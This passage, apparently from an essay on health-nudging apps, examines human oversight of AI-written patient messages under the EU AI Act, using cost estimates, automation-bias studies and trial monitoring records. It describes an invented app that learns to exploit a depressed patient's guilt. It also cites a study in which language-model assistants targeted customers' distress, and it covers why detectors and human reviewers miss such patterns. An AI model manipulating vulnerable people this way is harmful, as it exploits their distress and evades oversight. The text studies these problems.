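Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback, rather than a special kind of nudge. Personalisation alone doesn't make something a hypernudge. For example, one programme texted American students about their applications for college funding, telling them to start, finish or prepare further documents depending on how far they had got. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge because a short computer script could do it and the messages changed only at set intervals. By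 his definition, the fixed-rules group in the Fitbit trial received ordinary nudges, while the group whose messages came from a learning algorithm received something much closer to a hypernudge.

This matters because Thaler and Sunstein's full definition, which Mills quotes, requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. A speed hump stops affecting a driver once he has passed it, whereas a hypernudge continues after a person ignores it. Each message from the heart-patient app takes a second to dismiss. But sixty a month, each adjusted to the patient's reaction to the last, may not be easy to avoid, and a patient who deletes the app to stop them also loses her tablet reminders. Each message can therefore meet the definition of a nudge even if the whole arrangement doesn't.

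Mills also describes a burden of experimentation, which arises because a system has to try different nudges on people to learn what works. An app can learn that guilt gets a particular patient walking only by making that patient feel guilty, probably several times.

### Thirty messages to one patient

Take an invented case. A man of 54 with long-standing depression is in cardiac rehabilitation, and the app sends him a walking message every day for 30 days. It learns from his steps in the half hour after each one. These are four of the thirty:

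- "You said your wife worries when you stay in. A short walk might reassure her."
- "Your rehab group meets on Tuesday. A walk today will help you keep up with them."
- "Your daughter is visiting on Sunday. Ten minutes now would be a good start."
- "You told us you don't want to be a burden. Shall we try five minutes?"

A nurse could reasonably approve any one of these messages, since each is gentle, optional and based on things he typed himself. But half of his thirty messages mention someone he might disappoint, and most of those arrive after he has typed that he feels low. Excessive guilt is a common symptom of depression, so these messages may get him out of the house more reliably than cheerful ones. The app counts each walk as a success because its reward measures steps, not how he felt.

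Reading every message wouldn't solve the problem if the nurse saw each one separately, among hundreds for other patients. Sampling would be worse, because if staff read a random 1% of all messages, they would have only about a 4% chance of seeing at least two of his thirty messages.

To find the pattern, the hospital needs a record of one patient over time. For each message, it should show the kind of appeal, what the patient had typed beforehand and how he responded. In his case it might look like this:

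| | Appeals to guilt | Other appeals |
|---|---|---|
| After he typed that he felt low | 10 | 2 |
| At other times | 5 | 13 |

If the app's choice of appeal had nothing to do with his mood, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. If the network ran the same check on 100,000 similar records, chance alone would produce nearly 400 such splits. The check can pick out patients whose messages a nurse should read in sequence, but it can't prove manipulation.

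Someone also has to label the appeals, and software does this imperfectly. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 language models acting as assistants for businesses with goals of their own. Twelve of the models targeted customers' distress or financial strain. Detectors trained to distinguish exploitative pushes from other pushes were 79% accurate with the assistant's reply alone and 83% accurate with the customer's message as well. General language models acting as judges reached 62% at best. The detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training.

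Suppose the hospital had a detector for appeals to guilt that was right 79% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. In the man's record, it would typically mark about 8 of the 12 messages after low moods and 7 of the other 18. A split like that occurs by chance about 13% of the time, so his month would no longer stand out.

The hospital could use better labels or a longer record. If the software chooses between named kinds of appeal, the overseer could also look up the probability it gave each kind after the patient reported a low mood, rather than guess from a small sample. This wouldn't help if appeals to guilt were grouped under a broad category such as "encouragement".

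Whether the pattern breaks Article 5 depends mostly on the harm. Recital 29 expressly includes harm that accumulates over time, and the European Commission accepts that psychological harm may not be apparent at first. Nobody at the company chose guilt as a technique, but the ban can cover techniques that a system learns. Long-standing depression may count as a disability, which would make Article 5(1)(b) relevant.

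The provider could argue that his depression got worse for other reasons. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee depression caused by unknown events in someone's private life, but that defence looks weak here because the man had been typing his low moods into the app. If he felt somewhat worse for a month and then recovered, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply, though the nurse should still stop the pattern.

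### When someone else chose the goal

A defender of the app could say that it is helping the man reach a goal he chose. He hopes to get fit, he signed up, and he might thank a friend who got him off the sofa by mentioning his daughter. The European Commission partly agrees. In one of its examples, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and the learners freely consent.

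This answers the complaint about motive well but not the complaint about bypassing reason, because someone who chooses a goal hasn't chosen every means of reaching it. The language learners agreed to the technique itself, whereas the man agreed to walk more and nobody asked whether he wanted to hear about the people he might let down. His depression also weakens the comparison with a friend, since a friend would probably notice that the remarks were hurting him and stop.

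A hospital's goals usually overlap with its patients' goals, but not always. The network wants fewer readmissions, and so do most people who have had a heart attack. Yet a target of 7,000 steps a day may not suit a woman who would rather save her strength for the garden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that steering someone away from a considered choice can benefit the population and still be paternalistic towards that person. It adds that a person's vulnerability or an imbalance of power can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong, and both apply to a patient who depends on the hospital for her care. Telling her "You're falling behind on your goal" would be deceptive if she never set that goal, whereas "Your rehab team suggests 7,000 steps" would be honest.

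An insurer's interests can diverge further from the customer's, because it saves money when customers stay healthy and sometimes also when they put off seeing a doctor. "Tiredness often passes, so give it a few days" could be sensible advice or a way to avoid paying for tests. It would help to know whether the insurer would still send the message if following it cost the insurer money, but a nurse can't find that out by reading the message.

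Software has trouble with this too. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, detectors could still spot exploitation when the business hid its goal, but they became much worse at attributing it to its source. They scored between 53% and 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Training on a mixture of hiding styles raised the score to 84%. It would be simpler for the provider to record who set each goal in the app and whether the patient agreed to it.

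## Whether people can review every message

The case against a human in the loop is that there are too many messages for people to read, some messages lose their value while they wait for approval, and reviewers miss errors even when they have time. Any one of these objections would be decisive if it were completely true. But Article 14 probably requires approval only for messages that could do serious and irreversible harm, such as advice on missed doses. An objection that holds for the heart-patient app's messages as a whole may not hold for this small group.

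### The number of messages

At full volume the app sends 200,000 messages a day. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take about 1,111 hours, or 139 eight-hour shifts. Because the app also runs at weekends, the network would need about 230 full-time nurses doing nothing else, assuming each works 220 days a year.

Twenty seconds is probably too short to review a message. The message about the river and the tablet has 26 words, which take six or seven seconds to read, leaving about 13 seconds to look for a reason not to send it. Figures from patient portals, the websites where patients write to their clinic, suggest that review takes longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If that is 7% of the response time, a reply still takes more than four minutes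 with a draft. Portal replies are longer than nudges and have to answer a question, but a nurse who opens the patient's record to check a nudge could easily need a minute.

| Case | Messages a day | Seconds each | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full volume | 200,000 | 20 | 1,111 | 139 |
| Full volume, with a look at the record | 200,000 | 60 | 3,333 | 417 |
| Full volume, skimmed | 200,000 | 5 | 278 | 35 |
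| The app stays silent at half its decision points | 100,000 | 20 | 556 | 69 |
| Three messages per patient a week | 42,857 | 20 | 238 | 30 |
| Only missed-dose messages, if they are one in 20 | 10,000 | 60 | 167 | 21 |

Skimming saves the most time per message, but five seconds is too short even to read the example above. That pace could also look like automation bias in the logs. Sending fewer messages is a better way to save time, and patients who tire of constant prompts might welcome it. Only the last row matters for Article 14. If the provider keeps missed-dose advice in the app, the network needs 21 shifts a day to approve it, which is a strong reason to take it out.

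Reviewing messages takes far less work when they come from reusable templates. The library in the Fitbit trial held about 155 messages, so a clinician who spent ten minutes on each would finish in about 26 hours and rarely have to repeat the review. This would check the wording but not whether a message suits a particular patient on a particular day.

The totals seem more reasonable per patient. Reviewing two messages a day at 20 seconds each takes 40 seconds per patient, or 56 minutes over a 12-week rehabilitation programme. If an hour of a nurse's time costs €40, that is about €37 per patient. A full year of review would cost €162 per patient and €16 million for the network. Plenty of hospital care costs more than that, so the volume of messages makes review expensive but does not prove it impossible. It is harder for the network to judge whether the nurse would do more good by spending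 the same 56 minutes on the phone to the patient.

### Messages that cannot wait

A prompt to resist a craving to smoke is of little use once the person has lit a cigarette. HeartSteps measures the effect of a walking suggestion by the steps taken in the next 30 minutes, so a suggestion that waits in a review queue for 25 of those minutes has lost most of its purpose.

Tight deadlines also increase the number of nurses needed. Suppose the app reaches its afternoon decision point for all 100,000 patients at half past four, and the network wants every message out within ten minutes. One nurse can clear 30 messages in that time, so the network would need 3,333 nurses working at once. Spreading the decision points evenly over a 14-hour day would cut this to about 80, plus some spare staff for busy moments.

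Many nudges can be written in advance, though. NudgeRank sends one a day, and so did the software in the Fitbit trial and the trial of texts for people with diabetes. A system like that can draft each day's messages the afternoon before, which gives staff the evening to check them. Most of the warning signs for the 68-year-old woman were already there the evening before. Her steps were falling, and her call about her breathing had been on record since Friday. A nurse who read the draft that evening would have had nearly as good a chance of stopping it as one who read it at half past four.

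The tablet reminder is different because it depends on whether she logs her morning dose, which no one can know the evening before. The app could draft a version for each case and have the nurse approve both. But if every message needed two versions, the number of texts staff had to read would double to 400,000, or 278 shifts' worth. It would take less staff time to generate only the sentence about walking and use a fixed, approved sentence for the tablet, such as one that tells patients to ask their pharmacist about a missed dose.

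An approval can also be out of date by morning. If the woman types at breakfast that her chest feels tight, the app should not send the message that a nurse approved at eight the previous evening. The simplest safeguard is for the app to cancel an approved walking message whenever the patient has written anything since the approval, because then the software doesn't have to recognise a symptom. Missing one walking message does a patient very little harm, but missing a tablet reminder could do more, so the app should still send the fixed sentence.

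The timing premise therefore mostly fails for daily encouragement. The larger trials tested daily messages, so a network that gave up half-hour timing would lose little that those trials have shown to work. The premise holds for cravings and other passing states, so the provider of a system that responds to them has to rely on limits set in advance.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

Hospitals already ask clinicians to check AI-written messages in patient portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which apparently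 covers the study that TechTarget describes, found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had unnecessary text to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers at the college analysed 146,000 portal conversations and found that correcting errors and cutting superfluous detail may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

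People who discard four drafts in five are clearly not approving everything they see. But how often they use drafts is a poor measure of how often they catch errors, since a doctor may discard a sound draft because it is wordy and send a faulty one because it reads well. A doctor who ignores a draft in the portal also has to write her own reply, and so has to think about the patient, while a nurse with 1,440 nudges to clear from the queue in a shift has no such reason to stop and think.

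Researchers have to plant errors to measure whether reviewers catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

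That gap understates the effect of a faulty answer, because the score averages all six cases. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the difference in the three faulty cases would be about 28 points. Some doctors also never looked at the advice; NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is harder than checking a nudge, but these doctors had twelve and a half minutes per case, almost 40 times as long as the nurse has per message.

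Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

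Showing reviewers the system's reasoning doesn't seem to help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from a language model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. These estimates are so imprecise that only their direction is of much use. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research on "false confirmation", in which an AI's answer matches a clinician's first impression and the clinician accepts it without checking either one. That happened in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and explanations made little difference. A cardiac nurse reviewing the app's messages is exposed to this error every few seconds, because she already believes that walking is good for heart patients and the messages keep matching that belief.

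People can also be very good at catching a machine's mistakes. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician who checks a note usually remembers the conversation it records and can see at once that a word is wrong. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot, since the reader has to notice what is absent. The problem with the river message is an omission, as nothing in its 26 words is false.

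Errors in the app would also be much rarer than in these experiments. Suppose one message in 1,000 is unsuitable, or 200 a day. A nurse who reviews 1,440 messages in a shift would see one or two of them. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad messages and wrongly block 2% of the good ones, they stop 160 bad messages and nearly 4,000 good ones, while 40 bad ones still reach patients. Reviewers would spend about seven hours reading for each bad message they stop. That might be justified to prevent a dangerous dose, but hardly to soften a bossy sentence. The true catch rate may be lower than 80%, because people check a system less carefully once it has proved reliable. Reviewers who read messages one at a time would also miss harm that shows only across a month of messages, even if they judged each message correctly.

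### What happens when people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on people deciding with the help of AI. The experiments were run before language models became common and published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

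The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

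A current language model may well be better than a nurse at wording messages that get a patient out of the house, but the nurse is more likely to know that the patient rang on Friday. If the same pattern holds, she will improve the result by checking for facts the app lacks, and may worsen it by second-guessing the wording.

Combinations of people and AI showed a loss in performance when people chose between fixed options, such as approving or blocking, and a gain when people created something. The gain was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A nurse might therefore contribute more by writing messages with the model than by approving finished ones.

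Vaccaro and colleagues measured outcomes such as accuracy, whereas Article 14 is about preventing harm, so their results don't settle whether review is worthwhile for safety. A nurse who blocks hundreds of harmless messages lowers the app's average performance, but could still prevent a patient's second heart attack by also blocking a harmful one.

### Who gets the blame

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that an unreliable human check can be worse than none. He compared what 41 policy documents from around the world require of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies then make flawed systems look acceptable.

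One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their own discretion over the sentence. The court was worried about errors and bias in the software. Green replies that discretion fixes neither problem, since judges often override such tools in ways that are harsher and racially biased. He says an institution that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

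Promising that a nurse approves every message in the heart-patient app could stop people from asking whether a language model should write about missed tablets at all. Laux's evidence that mentioning a human in the loop can raise trust at first makes this worry realistic. But Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his argument counts against having a nurse review each message, not against having doctors decide beforehand what the app may say. Much of his evidence also comes from courts and police forces, where the person may have strong views about the defendant. Green would still allow human oversight, but public bodies would have to produce evidence that the proposed form works before using the algorithm.

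Green also complains that people get blamed for a system's failures. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protects the reputation of the technology and whoever built it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

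Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on misleading instruments, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

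The nurse reviewing the queue is in a similar position. She has 20 seconds to check a friendly message and a step count before she has to move on. If the woman collapses by the river, the log will record who approved the message and when, but not who decided that 20 seconds was enough or who left the phone records out of the nurse's display.

Powerlessness may also change how overseers see their own role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with a drone crash than those who had a choice. The experiment measured feelings and doesn't prove that such people watch less carefully, but it does mean that a hospital can't count on a nurse to feel responsible just because the procedure names her as the overseer.

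In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use in marketing to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how kind their products are to the environment. The term "loop" comes from robotics, where sensors send signals to a controller and instructions come back. A person can join such a loop and steer it. In most decision systems nothing comes back to the person, so the phrase misdescribes the arrangement and lets readers imagine a better one. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has demonstrated it.

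Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common humanwashing is, and they overstate what the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues shows. They infer from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but it supports only the weaker claim that, with a better model, adding a person may do worse than the model alone. Their test is still useful. A hospital that advertises "a nurse approves every message" could publish how many messages its nurses block and how many planted errors they catch. If it doesn't know these numbers, it has no grounds for presenting the approval as a safeguard.

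### What an effective reviewer needs

The studies of missed errors describe reviewers in particular circumstances, many of which a hospital can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that must all hold for a person to reduce risk reliably.

| Condition | What it means | For the nurse at the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens | She can block a message before the app sends it |
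| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | She sees the patient's record, including Friday's call |
| Self-control | She can act on her own decision and keep her attention on the task | She is rested and doesn't read 1,440 messages in a row |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her manager doesn't judge her by how many messages she clears |

On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A hospital can therefore use them to recognise a moral crumple zone in advance. If the nurse has a button but no access to the record, she isn't an effective overseer, and it would be unfair to blame her for what she couldn't know.

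Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and don't say how much is enough. Their list of conditions explains why a stop button and a training certificate achieve little alone, since neither changes the overseer's attention or motives. Even accountability can make oversight worse. A nurse who must write a report each time she blocks a message may approve doubtful ones to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the same conditions to the design of the job, arguing that overseers need stimulating work, some autonomy and a sense that their contribution matters. Reading near-identical encouragements all day offers none of these. Langer and colleagues mention that a compliance checklist could include a maximum duration for oversight tasks.

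Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting them later. Green agrees that training can reduce automation bias but says it can't eliminate it. In the Pakistani trial, doctors still followed bad advice after taking the course. Because all 44 had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

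A change to the interface has now improved doctors' scores in a randomised test. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

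This is encouraging, and it suits a queue because a nurse can read a coloured light at a glance. But the models can only warn of an error if they have the information needed to spot it. In the trial, that information was in the written case. If the app's warning models don't have the record of Friday's call, they will give the river message a green light, and the nurse will have one more reason to approve it.

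Another method is to have reviewers make their own choice before they see the AI's answer. The nurse could look at a patient's recent data, choose between a walking message, a tablet reminder, a phone call and no contact, and only then see what the app proposes. If the two differed, she would look more closely. Green and Sterz et al. both cite evidence that this method improves decisions, though people like such systems less. The method also takes longer than 20 seconds, so it suits the 10,000 missed-dose messages better than the other 190,000.

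Software can also choose which messages a person reads. Suppose it picks out 2% of them, or 4,000 a day, and a nurse spends three minutes on each. That takes 200 hours, or 25 shifts instead of 139. If the software picks out 90% of the bad messages and the nurses, with more time, catch 90% of those, they stop 81% of the bad messages, about the same as in the earlier example, with less than a fifth of the staff. These numbers are invented, and the nurses' 90% is more doubtful than the software's, given how the doctors did with more than 12 minutes per case. Still, the calculation shows that reading every message isn't automatically the safest option, because time spent on harmless messages leaves less for risky ones.

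### Coaching programmes that keep a person involved

In health coaching, there is little evidence on the caseloads of people who approve AI-written advice or on the outcomes of their review. The university pilot described earlier, in which a teacher supervised exercise plans drafted with ChatGPT, couldn't show whether the supervision made the plans safer.

*Gamified Optimized Diabetes Management With Artificial Intelligence–Powered Rural Telehealth Intervention (GODART)* is a trial protocol, with no results yet, that divides the work differently. Participants get weekly coaching calls for 24 weeks, either from a human coach or from an automated system. Even in the automated version, a coach looks at each person's week. The software flags whether carbohydrate and saturated fat intake was too high and which foods were responsible, the coach enters suggestions that fit the person's goals, and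 the automated system delivers them by phone. Writing the dietary advice, which is left to the coach, is the kind of creative task where Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better.

A completed trial gives some idea of what patients lose when software replaces a human coach. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* summarises the trial, in which Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) compared a diabetes prevention programme led by human coaches with an AI-led one that sent daily personalised notifications. After 12 months, 12.6% of the AI group and 12.4% of the coached group had reached a combined target for weight loss and exercise. More people in the AI group started the programme (93% against 83%) and finished it (64% against 50%). Slightly more people in the coached group met a stricter weight target (20% against 17%).

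So human coaches added little to the average result, at least in this trial. The trial is much weaker evidence about safety, because the AI group had only 183 people. Even if no message had harmed any of them, the true risk could be as high as 1.6% a year, which would mean 1,600 patients harmed each year in an app with 100,000. To find out whether approval protects patients, a hospital would have to send the same AI-written messages to two large groups, with a nurse approving the messages for only one.

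A weekly routine like the one in the diabetes protocol would fit within the staff time in the volume calculation. Forty seconds per patient per day adds up to four minutes and 40 seconds a week, enough for a nurse to look at one patient's steps, replies and recent messages together. She would have a fair chance of noticing a call about breathlessness, or that half of a depressed man's messages mention someone he might disappoint. She could not stop a bad message on the day the app wrote it, so advice on missed doses would still need to be approved in advance or removed.

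## Supervising the rules and the results instead of each message

Staff can control the app without reading every message by deciding in advance what it may send, watching what happens to patients, and stopping it when something goes wrong. NudgeRank already works largely this way for more than a million people in Singapore. The hospital network could use seven such controls for the heart-patient app, and each has gaps.

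| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved message library | False or dangerous wording | A sound message that goes to the wrong patient |
| Limits on content and frequency | Topics and quantities that someone thought to rule out | Dangers nobody foresaw |
| A reward that people choose | Excessive prompting, if the reward counts it as a cost | Anything the reward doesn't measure, such as breathlessness |
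| Alerts | Crashes, missing data, unusual totals | Faults that leave the totals looking normal |
| Comparison group without nudges | Nudges that are useless or harmful on average | Rare harm to a few people |
| Version control | Which change caused a problem | A problem nobody has noticed yet |
| Stop with a fallback | Further harm once someone notices a fault | Harm before that point |

### Limits that people set in advance

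A library of approved messages works best when the software only chooses between them. If a language model writes the messages, the nearest equivalent is a set of approved sentences with gaps for facts such as yesterday's step count. Patients would probably lose little from this restriction, judging by the trial evidence so far.

Limits on content depend on whether software can recognise what they forbid. A filter can find every message with a number followed by "mg", and a cap of one message a day needs only a counter. "Never make a patient feel guilty" is a rule about meaning, so another AI has to judge whether a message breaks it, and it will sometimes be wrong. The network can avoid part of this problem by restricting what information the model receives. A model that never receives what patients type about their families can't use a daughter's visit to persuade a patient to be more active.

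Someone can also loosen a limit. Chiam and colleagues describe NudgeRank's filters, including the daily maximum, as fully configurable to the business needs of the health programme. A manager under pressure to raise step counts could increase the maximum from one nudge a day to five. The network therefore has to decide who may change a limit and who else must agree.

### How staff supervised a learning algorithm in a tooth-brushing trial

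Oralytics is an American app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days and used an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, a bandit algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its policy using the data collected so far from all participants.

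Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe the limits on the algorithm. It chose only whether to send a prompt, and other software picked the prompt at random from three categories, such as feedback on recent brushing. The designers kept the probability of sending within a fixed range and set a minimum and maximum number of prompts per person. They also chose the reward:

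*Reward = brushing quality − cost of sending a prompt*

The penalty was zero when no prompt went out. A prompt added one penalty if the person already brushed well and had recently received many prompts, and another if recent prompts passed a second threshold, however well the person brushed. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the team used the penalties only to help the algorithm learn, and judged candidate algorithms by brushing quality. A hospital could do the same, so that staff don't judge the app by the score it learns to raise.

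Staff checked a dashboard every day to see how many prompts each participant had received, and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low. Software also emailed the engineers about faults, which the team had sorted in advance into three levels. Red faults, such as far too many prompts, spoil a participant's experience or the trial's data. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green faults only need a written record, so that researchers can allow for them later.

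The team also prepared fallbacks, which are simple, pre-approved behaviours that a system reverts to when something goes wrong. Each morning the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and sent it to the phone. If the phone lost contact with the server, it followed the latest schedule it had. If the system couldn't draw up a schedule properly, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If data were missing or garbled, the algorithm left them out of its next update.

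Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report what went wrong:

| Fault | How often | What the fallback did |
|---|---|---|
| Data about app use were missing or garbled | Twice | Left the data out of the update |
| The algorithm crashed | Twice | Phones followed their stored schedules |
| The algorithm lost its database connection | Three times | Scheduled prompts at random, with a 50% chance |
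| Some phones received blank schedules | Once | None reported; staff noticed the fault |

The fallbacks kept prompts going out during the crashes and lost connections. When the paper appeared, the team still didn't know why the database connection had failed.

The blank schedules are the most useful case for a hospital. Staff noticed on the dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that passed its schedules to the phones hadn't waited long enough to collect them all. The team fixed this on the next business day and recorded it as a green fault because the algorithm itself hadn't failed. It was more serious for the participants, whose phones had no prompts to show. A hospital should classify faults by what reaches patients, and an alert that counts phones with nothing scheduled would be easy to build.

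The same paper covers MiWaves, a 2024 trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants, but the change did not carry over to the algorithm's list of participants, so some people got the treatment meant for someone else. The team fixed the problem within a day and classed it as yellow. The same mistake with tablet reminders in the heart-patient app would deserve the highest level.

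Both trials checked whether the algorithm sent an unreasonable number of prompts, and it never did. That is reassuring, but Oralytics had only about 11,000 decision points, which the heart-patient app would pass in 80 minutes. The monitoring also covered software failures but not harm to participants. That makes sense for tooth brushing, where a badly timed prompt is a nuisance, but the walking message to the breathless 68-year-old woman would have passed all these checks.

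### What a safe stop means for patients who rely on reminders

A 50% chance of a prompt is a reasonable fallback for tooth brushing but would be a bad one for heart patients, who need their tablets every day. Some people could also get walking prompts that their nurse had paused.

Silence isn't always safe either. Suppose one patient in 20 would forget a tablet without the reminder. Switching off the whole app for a day would then cause 5,000 missed doses, perhaps to prevent 20 harmful messages. Many missed doses do no harm, but a gap in the drugs that prevent clots after a stent can be dangerous. A single stop button should therefore do different things for different functions:

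| Function | After the stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Walking messages | Silence | Patients lose some encouragement |
| Tablet reminders | A fixed reminder at the prescribed time | The prescription may have changed |
| Advice on missed doses | A fixed sentence that refers patients to their pharmacist | The pharmacy may be closed |
| Reply box | It closes and shows a phone number | A patient with symptoms may not ring |

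Fixed reminders should be stored on the phone, as in Oralytics, so that they continue if the server fails. But an offline phone will keep showing reminders from an old schedule, even after a cardiologist has stopped the drug. The network could make stored reminders expire after, say, three days without contact, and have the phone display a message asking the patient to follow the printed medication list instead. Three days is a compromise between the risk of outdated reminders and the risk of having none. Staff should also test the stop on a small group before launch, because the fallback software can also fail.

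### What reading one message in a hundred can find

Alerts can count messages, but they can't detect whether a friendly sentence is harmful. Staff can check for this by reading a random sample. Checking 1% of the 200,000 daily messages means reading 2,000, which takes about 11 hours a day at 20 seconds each.

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, or 20 a day. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

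*1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%*

If reviewers miss half of the harmful messages they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to 9.5% a day. Over 30 days that chance reaches 95%, but by then the app has sent about 600 harmful messages and the reviewers have caught about three.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If a bad update made 1 message in 100 harmful, reviewers working through the day would catch the first one after about two and a half hours on average, by which time 200 harmful messages would have gone out.

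Staff can use a sample to estimate how often messages are harmful, which helps the network decide whether to keep a topic or reverse an update. The estimate is imprecise when harm is rare. Three catches among 60,000 messages are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 7,000. Staff would then have to double the rate to allow for what reviewers missed, and they would know to do so only if they had tested the reviewers with planted errors.

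Checking a sample of messages does very little for the person who gets a harmful one. There is a 99% chance that no staff member reads the message to the 68-year-old woman, and if staff check the sample after sending, reading her message comes too late to help her. She benefits only if staff caught the same fault in an earlier message and someone fixed it.

Staff could instead spend the same 11 hours a day reading every message sent to a sample of patients. One patient's 60 messages for a month take 20 minutes to read, so reviewers could cover about 1,000 patients each month. If the app had repeatedly used guilt on 500 of the 100,000 patients, the sample would include about five of them. That is probably enough for reviewers to discover the pattern, which they would miss if they read scattered messages, but the depressed man of 54 would still have only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

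### Finding out whether patients are worse off

The app could be doing harm even if every sampled message looks fine. The direct way to find out is to randomly select some patients to receive no nudges and compare them with the rest. Those patients could keep their fixed tablet reminders, so that nobody loses anything known to matter.

Oralytics had no control group, because every participant got the app. Since the app sent prompts partly at random, researchers could still compare brushing after a prompt with brushing when none was sent. That comparison can show whether a prompt works in the short term, but not whether 70 days of prompts leave people better off. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) announced a second phase with a randomised control group for spring 2025.

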